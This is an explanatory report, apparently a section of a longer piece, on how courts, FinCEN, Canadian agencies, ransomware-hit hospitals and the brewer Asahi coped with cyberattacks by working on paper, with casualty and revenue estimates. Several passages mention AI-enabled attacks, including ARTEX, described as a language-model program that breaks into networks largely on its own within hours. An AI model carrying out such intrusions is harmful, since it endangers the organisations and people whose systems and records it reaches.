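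The judiciary is also strengthening the electronic system. Eslinger (2026), in *PACER Fees Will Rise To Fund Cyber Defense Upgrades*, reported a temporary increase in the fees for reading court records online, to fund an upgrade that could cost $800 million. People who read only public documents will therefore help pay to secure a system that also holds sealed ones.

Even paper correspondence can depend on a network. BAE Systems runs the centre that produces and sends notices for every federal bankruptcy court. U.S. Courts' *Cybersecurity Incident Disrupting Bankruptcy Court Operations* (2026) reported in October that an incident at the company had disrupted the service nationwide.

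### How shutdowns in the United States and Canada interrupted services

The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) and Canada's foreign ministry switched systems off after finding intruders, whereas the courts changed how they store records before the next break-in. FinCEN collects reports of suspicious transactions from banks and passes information to investigators. In late November 2026, it disclosed unauthorised access to "a limited subset of its systems" and took some systems offline.

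Network Security Magazine's *U.S. Treasury’s FinCEN Takes Some Systems Offline After Cyber Intrusion* reports that automated batch submissions, which let a bank send many reports together, had started failing earlier, on November 18. FinCEN has not confirmed that the intrusion caused the failures. The main filing website stayed up, though the agency warned that some services might be unavailable.

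On November 24, FinCEN gave affected filers until December 30 to submit anything due between November 18 and December 29. A report due on November 18 could therefore be filed up to 42 days after its original deadline. Help Net Security's *US agency tracking money laundering is latest casualty* (2026) notes that the extension also covers some reports on who owns companies.

The extension protects banks from penalties, but investigators still have to wait for suspicious activity reports. These reports go into the database that FinCEN uses to support criminal, tax and national security investigations, according to CyberScoop's *FinCEN investigates cybersecurity incident, takes systems offline*. Banks still have to monitor transactions and can use a telephone hotline for urgent cases, which should get an obvious terrorist payment to the police quickly. The hotline helps much less with a pattern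 of small transfers that becomes suspicious only when an investigator compares reports from several banks.

It is unclear how well the fallback worked. Freedom Bunker's *Treasury Hacked Hours After CIA* (2026) repeats a claim by Catherine Rampell, a journalist at The Bulwark, that banks had to file suspicious activity reports manually while the batch system was down. According to her source, some of the manual filings were failing too. FinCEN has not addressed either claim.

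Canada's interruption was shorter. On November 25, the foreign ministry discovered a breach of the online system companies use to apply for permits to trade in controlled goods such as firearms. The ministry took the system offline, added protections and restored it on November 28, so exporters probably couldn't use it for up to three days. BetaKit reports that the breach affected 4,600 people or organisations and 125,000 documents.

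Two days after restoring the permit system, the government disclosed several weeks of unauthorised activity on its networks, apparently by attackers using AI-enabled tools. It warned that it might take some public websites and services offline while it installed security patches. KIOS's *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026) describes any such shutdowns as precautionary. The announcement did not identify the attackers or the services that might close.

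In a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026), the government said that many of the techniques and vulnerabilities are well known, but that AI gives organisations "less time to respond". The article also reports that attackers had targeted the European Commission with ARTEX, a program that uses a language model to carry out attacks largely on its own. The Commission detected that attack on October 22, and by November 19 it had restored most of the applications it had shut down.

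An agency that waits until it notices an intruder may have very little time to respond. Freedom Bunker cites an FBI warning that ARTEX can sometimes go from first contact to privileged access in under three hours. Canada had been detecting suspicious activity for weeks. Taking a system offline can stop further theft and give staff time to fix it, but it can't recover documents already copied.

Keeping a record on paper protects it from a network attack even if nobody notices the attack. Paper would suit FinCEN poorly, though, because its investigators need to search reports from thousands of banks, while a judge usually needs to read one sealed document in one case. FinCEN could perhaps keep older reports on a separate network and leave only new ones on the filing system. A break-in to the filing system would then expose fewer reports, but investigators would need access to both systems.

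### How paper records become digital again

Most paper filings begin as digital files. The lawyer in Norfolk wrote her filing on a computer, and her client probably has the design on several more. The court's paper rule doesn't remove those copies, so an intruder who can't get the filing from the court can try the law firm.

Suppose the court, two law firms and their two clients each have a digital copy of a sealed document. If each copy has an independent 2% chance per year of being exposed by a breach, the chance that at least one leaks that year is about 9.6%. Taking the court's copy offline lowers this only to about 7.8%. The court as a whole benefits much more, because one breach of CM/ECF could expose sealed documents from thousands of cases. Paper is therefore better at preventing bulk theft than at protecting a single document that a determined attacker wants.

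Printing or copying a record can create another digital copy of it. The Indiana Court Times (2010) warned court staff that copiers made since 2002 very likely contain a hard drive that may store images of whatever people copy, scan or email. Someone who buys an old copier could recover those images. *Don't Forget Copiers, Scanners and Fax Machines in Your Data Security Program* (Lambiotte, 2015) adds that most modern printers and scanners are as vulnerable to attack as computers. A lawyer who prints a sealed filing on an office printer may therefore leave a copy on a networked machine.

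The lawyer who receives the paper may also scan it, because a searchable file is easier to work with than a folder of paper. If he saves the scan in his firm's shared storage, the firm's AI assistant may be able to search it. An intruder might also be able to search it, with or without AI. A court could forbid recipients from scanning sealed documents, or require them to keep any scan on a computer with no network connection. Either rule would be hard to enforce in a case with several law firms and dozens of expert witnesses.

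Courts sometimes put documents back on the network themselves. Maryland's court can send its own sealed orders by "secure electronic means" instead of by post, which is faster but uses a network. Under the 2024 guidance, judges should set a date for ending or reviewing a document's highly sensitive status, and return the document to the electronic system as soon as the situation allows. This keeps the offline archive small, but a document kept safe on paper for two years could be exposed in the next breach once it is back in CM/ECF.

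## What hospitals and a brewer lost when they worked on paper

The courts chose to work on paper, but some hospitals and a Japanese brewer had to after criminals attacked them with ransomware, malicious software that locks an organisation's files until it pays. Their staff went back to forms, telephones and fax machines. None of them was trying to keep records from an AI system. Most of the hospital attacks date from 2014 to 2021, and the brewer's reports do not mention AI.

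These failures were sudden, so the losses were probably larger than a planned move to paper would cause. A court that plans the move can print what it needs, train its staff, and keep its email. An attacked hospital may lose its scanners and drug-dispensing machines along with its records, and it has no printed copies of the files it can no longer open. But the failures were also short, which limited the losses, because staff can work overtime and neighbouring hospitals can take extra patients for a few weeks but not for years. The cases are also weak evidence about what paper protects, because the attackers were already inside the network when staff switched to paper.

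### Patients and deaths at attacked hospitals

Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) made the most careful measurements, in *Hacked to Pieces?*. They built a database of ransomware attacks between 2016 and 2021 and linked it to claims from Medicare, the US government health insurance mostly for people aged 65 and over. They compared 148 attacked hospitals with 873 others in the same states but in different referral regions, the areas where patients usually travel for specialised care. Hospitals in the same region would have been a poor comparison because they receive the patients an attacked hospital turns away.

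Hospitals that were attacked already had more Medicare admissions and a higher death rate than those that were not (3.1% against 2.7%), so attackers did not choose at random. But none of the ten characteristics that Neprash and colleagues checked, including admissions and deaths in the previous week, predicted when a hospital would be attacked. They therefore compared each hospital with itself before the attack, and checked the results against a second group of hospitals that were attacked at least five weeks later.

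Patient volume fell by 17–24% in the first week and recovered within three weeks, according to the published abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). In a study of 15 Californian hospitals, emergency visits and admissions fell more slowly, by about 8% in the first week and 16% in the second, and took up to eight weeks to recover (Medical Xpress, 2024). The two studies cover partly different hospitals and years, so it is hard to say which pattern is more typical.

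To measure deaths, Neprash and colleagues looked at patients who were already in hospital when the attack began, so a change in whom the hospital admitted cannot explain the result. They compared these patients with others who had been admitted in the previous five weeks and whose stays had ended before the attack. Patients with long stays are more likely to be in hospital on any given day and tend to be sicker, so some difference in deaths would be expected even without an attack. The researchers measured the same difference at the comparison hospitals and subtracted it.

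That left about 13 extra deaths per 1,000 of these patients, a 34% rise over the average of 37. With the second comparison group, the rise was 38%. The true figure in the first comparison could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 21 extra deaths per 1,000. Leaving out the two largest attacks reduced the estimate only slightly, to between 11 and 12, but widened the margin of error until it just included zero.

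These deaths can't be attributed to paper alone, because some of the hospitals also lost the machines they used to diagnose and treat people. In an earlier version of the study, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay found that revenue from outpatient imaging fell by 44% in the first week and that 26% fewer emergency patients arrived by ambulance, though the number of doctors and nurses at work hardly changed. A hospital that moved only its records to paper would keep its machines.

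The average also includes many attacks that caused little or no disruption. The earlier version found that deaths rose by 36–55% in the 31 attacks where news reports described diverted ambulances or delayed care, although its other estimates changed before publication. It found no similar rise in readmissions or in deaths within 30 days of discharge.

### What staff and neighbouring hospitals reported

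McGlave and colleagues also collected accounts from staff. At the University of Vermont Medical Center in 2020, an attack disabled the technology that delivers chemotherapy. A nurse said the only experience comparable to the following weeks was working in a burn unit after the Boston Marathon bombing. In 2022, during an attack on the hospital chain CommonSpirit Health, emergency nurses in Silverdale, Washington, reportedly called 911 because they had more patients than they could care for.

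A hospital's patient numbers can recover long before its computer systems do. Attackers hit Johnson Memorial Health in Franklin, Indiana, at the start of October 2021, just after a surge of Covid patients. KFF Health News' *What One Hospital’s Slow Recovery From a Cyberattack Means for Patients* reports that the hospital's small IT team spent months on the recovery.

Some of the delay occurred at hospitals that had not been attacked. Researchers at UC San Diego studied emergency care near an attacked hospital. In the weeks after the attack, more than 600 additional patients waited in the emergency room, and the number who left without seeing a doctor more than doubled (Michigan Public, 2023). Neprash and colleagues found no significant rise in deaths at neighbouring hospitals across their whole sample. Both findings may be right, since longer waits don't always lead to deaths and one badly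 affected city can differ from the average.

McGlave and colleagues estimated that an attack cost an average hospital $1.5 million in revenue, about 0.7% of its annual operating revenue. The estimate excludes legal and investigation costs and the labour of typing up the paper records afterwards.

### Asahi's nine weeks of telephone and fax orders

Asahi, Japan's largest brewer, worked by hand for much longer. Its systems began to fail at about 7 a.m. on September 29, 2025. Asahi Group Holdings' *Measures to Prevent Recurrence of System Disruption by a Cyberattack* (2026) reports that the attackers had entered through network equipment at one of the group's sites about ten days earlier. They obtained administrator privileges and explored the servers, mainly after business hours, before releasing the ransomware.

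The attackers encrypted several servers and some staff computers. Asahi caused much of the remaining shutdown itself by trying to contain the attack. By about 11 a.m. it had begun to disconnect its network. It cut the internet connection, remote access and the links between roughly 300 sites, which isolated the data centre and made every system in it unavailable. In effect, the company air-gapped its systems in a morning, with no time to prepare its staff. It also suspended its backup system to protect the stored copies, and later restored its systems from them. Its chief executive said that it had not paid the ransom, according to The Nation Thailand's *Japan and ASEAN cooperate on cybersecurity measures*.

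Brewing restarted within days, but Asahi could not take orders or arrange deliveries electronically. The Independent's *Asahi forced to take orders by fax* describes employees who took orders by telephone, wrote them out by hand or visited customers, then faxed shipping instructions. A wholesaler interviewed in the BBC's *How hackers forced brewing giant Asahi back to pen and paper* faxed handwritten orders and received a fax back when the lorries were ready to leave. He was getting about 10–20% of his usual supply. Staff also used spreadsheets, according to a senior executive quoted in Newsweek's *Is beer the answer to AI cyberattacks?* (2026).

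Asahi gave priority to its main brands, especially Super Dry beer, and postponed the launch of 12 new products. Normal service returned in stages:

| Date | What returned |
|---|---|
| October 2, 2025 | Beer production at six breweries |
| October 15 | Shipments of more than a dozen further products |
| December 2 | Electronic ordering for food |
| December 3 | Electronic ordering for beer and soft drinks |
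| February 2026 | Normal delivery times |
| April 7, 2026 (planned) | Shipments of every Asahi Breweries product |

The last date comes from Jiji Press's *Japan's Asahi Breweries to Fully Resume Shipments in April* (2026). Asahi therefore took orders by hand for about nine weeks but needed more than six months to offer its full range again.

Reports conflict on how much Asahi shipped in that time. Insurance Journal's *Cyberattack Cripples Asahi Operations, Lifts Rival Brewers* (2025) quotes a spokesperson who put November shipments at 10% of normal. But Insurance Journal's *Japan’s Asahi Aims to Restore Logistics by February Following Cyberattack* (2025) reports that October sales at the three main Japanese businesses had fallen by only 10–40%. The 10% may cover only some of the shipments, because sales could hardly have held up so well if nine-tenths of the goods had not shipped. The revenue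 figures are better evidence. From October to December, revenue was a little over 80% of the previous year's level for beer, about 70% for soft drinks and about 90% for food.

Working on paper accounts for only part of this loss. Electronic ordering had been back for a month by January, but Just Drinks reports that sales of beer and similar drinks were still 11% lower than a year before, and sales of soft drinks were 16% lower. Delivery times were still restricted, and some customers had probably changed brands. During the shortage, restaurant chains had talked of switching to rival beers.

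### Search, speed, copying errors and access records

Lost speed is the only one of these losses that anyone measured well at Asahi. A drop of roughly 10–30% in revenue over three months is large, but smaller than one might expect from a national drinks company working by fax. Taking orders by hand gets slower as the number of products grows, which would explain why Asahi concentrated on a few brands. But the food business lost the least revenue, even though it was handling 944 items by December, compared with 107 for beer. Other differences between the businesses must have mattered too, perhaps including how much stock shops already had.

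The loss of search was more serious in hospitals. An employee of Universal Health Services, a chain attacked in 2020, said that staff had no access to patients' files or history and doctors could not see X-rays or CT scans. A planned paper archive would at least contain the old files, though somebody would have to fetch each one and only one person could use it at a time. A doctor might wait ten minutes for one patient's chart, and a hospital could spend weeks finding every patient taking a recalled drug.

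Companies also need to add up their records. Asahi postponed its third-quarter results, which it had planned to publish on November 12, and later delayed its annual results too. The investigation may have caused some of this delay, but a company that had lost access to its business systems would likely report late anyway.

Copying errors are harder to assess because neither insurance claims nor sales figures record them, but they could be common. Suppose each order has 20 lines, and people make a mistake 1% of the time when they copy a line. If someone copies a customer's handwritten order once, about 18% of orders will contain at least one error. If an employee writes down a telephone order, types it into a spreadsheet and then copies it onto a fax for the warehouse, about 45% will. An electronic order avoids these steps, although the customer can still type the wrong number.

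When the computers return, hospitals have to copy their paper notes into them, or the next doctor won't find them. In an invented case, a hospital admits 450 patients during three weeks on paper and fills in 20 sheets for each. At three minutes a sheet, entering them takes 450 hours, or about 11 weeks for one full-time clerk. If each sheet has 30 entries and the clerk gets one in 200 wrong, the electronic records will contain 1,350 mistakes. Most will be harmless, but a wrong dose or a missing allergy could injure someone months later. Having a second clerk retype everything and comparing the two versions would catch most of the mistakes but double the labour.

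Besides lacking an access log, paper makes changes hard to trace. A crossed-out quantity shows that somebody altered the order, but often not who did it or whether the goods had already left. In a hospital, the same uncertainty about a drug chart would make it much harder to investigate a patient's death.

Electronic logs are not always adequate either. Asahi's investigators could not determine exactly when the attackers first got in or rule out that personal information was stolen from the company's servers, so Asahi had to treat about 1.9 million people's details as possibly exposed. By February 2026 it had confirmed that about 115,500 people's details were exposed. With a planned paper archive and a carefully kept register, investigators might get a clearer answer about a small number of files, but nobody could keep such a register for 1.9 million customers and employees.

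### Whether paper helps against AI-enabled attacks

On December 3, 2026, Newsweek used Asahi's experience to ask whether organisations that had been slow to give up paper and fax might cope best with attackers who use AI. The attackers' AI systems can find and test weaknesses faster than people can, but they can't hack a handwritten order. The article's case for paper is mainly that it helps organisations survive an attack, rather than prevent one.

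Amundi, Europe's largest fund manager, had also discussed what it would do if the internet failed for several days. The company would use fax machines and possibly old mobile phones that don't need the internet, according to The Straits Times' *Faxes and analogue phones*. El Cronista's *La caída de Microsoft revivió un dispositivo del siglo pasado en Japón* reports that the Japanese cities of Kumamoto and Joetsu asked people to use fax for urgent matters when Microsoft's email service failed for more than 20 hours in November 2026.

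A fallback is useful whatever causes the failure. Nick Andersen, acting director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, made a broader version of this point that month, though he did not recommend paper in particular. He was concerned that attention to flaws found by AI had pushed aside the work of building systems that can withstand any disruption (Starks, 2026, *Cyberattack or no, parade of tech outages highlight need for resilient systems*).

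Fax has a poor record of preventing attacks. Japanese organisations reported more than 600 cyber incidents by early October 2026, already more than in all of 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Millions of personal records in Japan, South Korea exposed*. One attack on a cloud provider forced Nissui, a frozen food distributor, to stop shipments to 1,200 business partners. Fax machines don't protect American organisations any better. Newsweek cites surveys in which 69% of Americans but only 38% of Japanese respondents used fax at work. In 2025, 74% of American hospitals still sent patient records by post or fax at least sometimes. These comparisons suggest that owning a fax machine does little to protect an organisation's computer network, but they don't prove that fax is useless, since nearly all the organisations that use it also have computer networks.

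Some fax machines can let an attacker into a network. In 2018, researchers at the security company Check Point showed that an attacker could take control of certain HP printers through their fax function, and might then reach the rest of the network. Internet fax services carry much the same risks as email. Even an ordinary telephone line may fail when the internet does if the telephone company uses the same equipment for both.

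Asahi's staff also began writing orders by hand only after the theft, so the switch to paper could not protect the data the attackers had taken. The courts' paper rules apply before a break-in, but scanning a document can undo the protection.

Asahi knew from experience how well its fax machines had worked, and it chose to keep its records digital. It removed its remote-access equipment, cut or limited the network connections of all its systems, and moved data from staff computers to cloud storage. It also planned faster backups and regular recovery drills. A security executive quoted by The Independent thought the slow recovery showed that Asahi had prepared badly, which suggests that a rehearsed fallback would have reduced its losses.

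A hospital might prepare by printing each patient's medicines and allergies every evening. After an attack, nurses would have a list at most a day old instead of a blank form. The hospital would have to pay for the printing, keep the sheets away from visitors and destroy the old ones.
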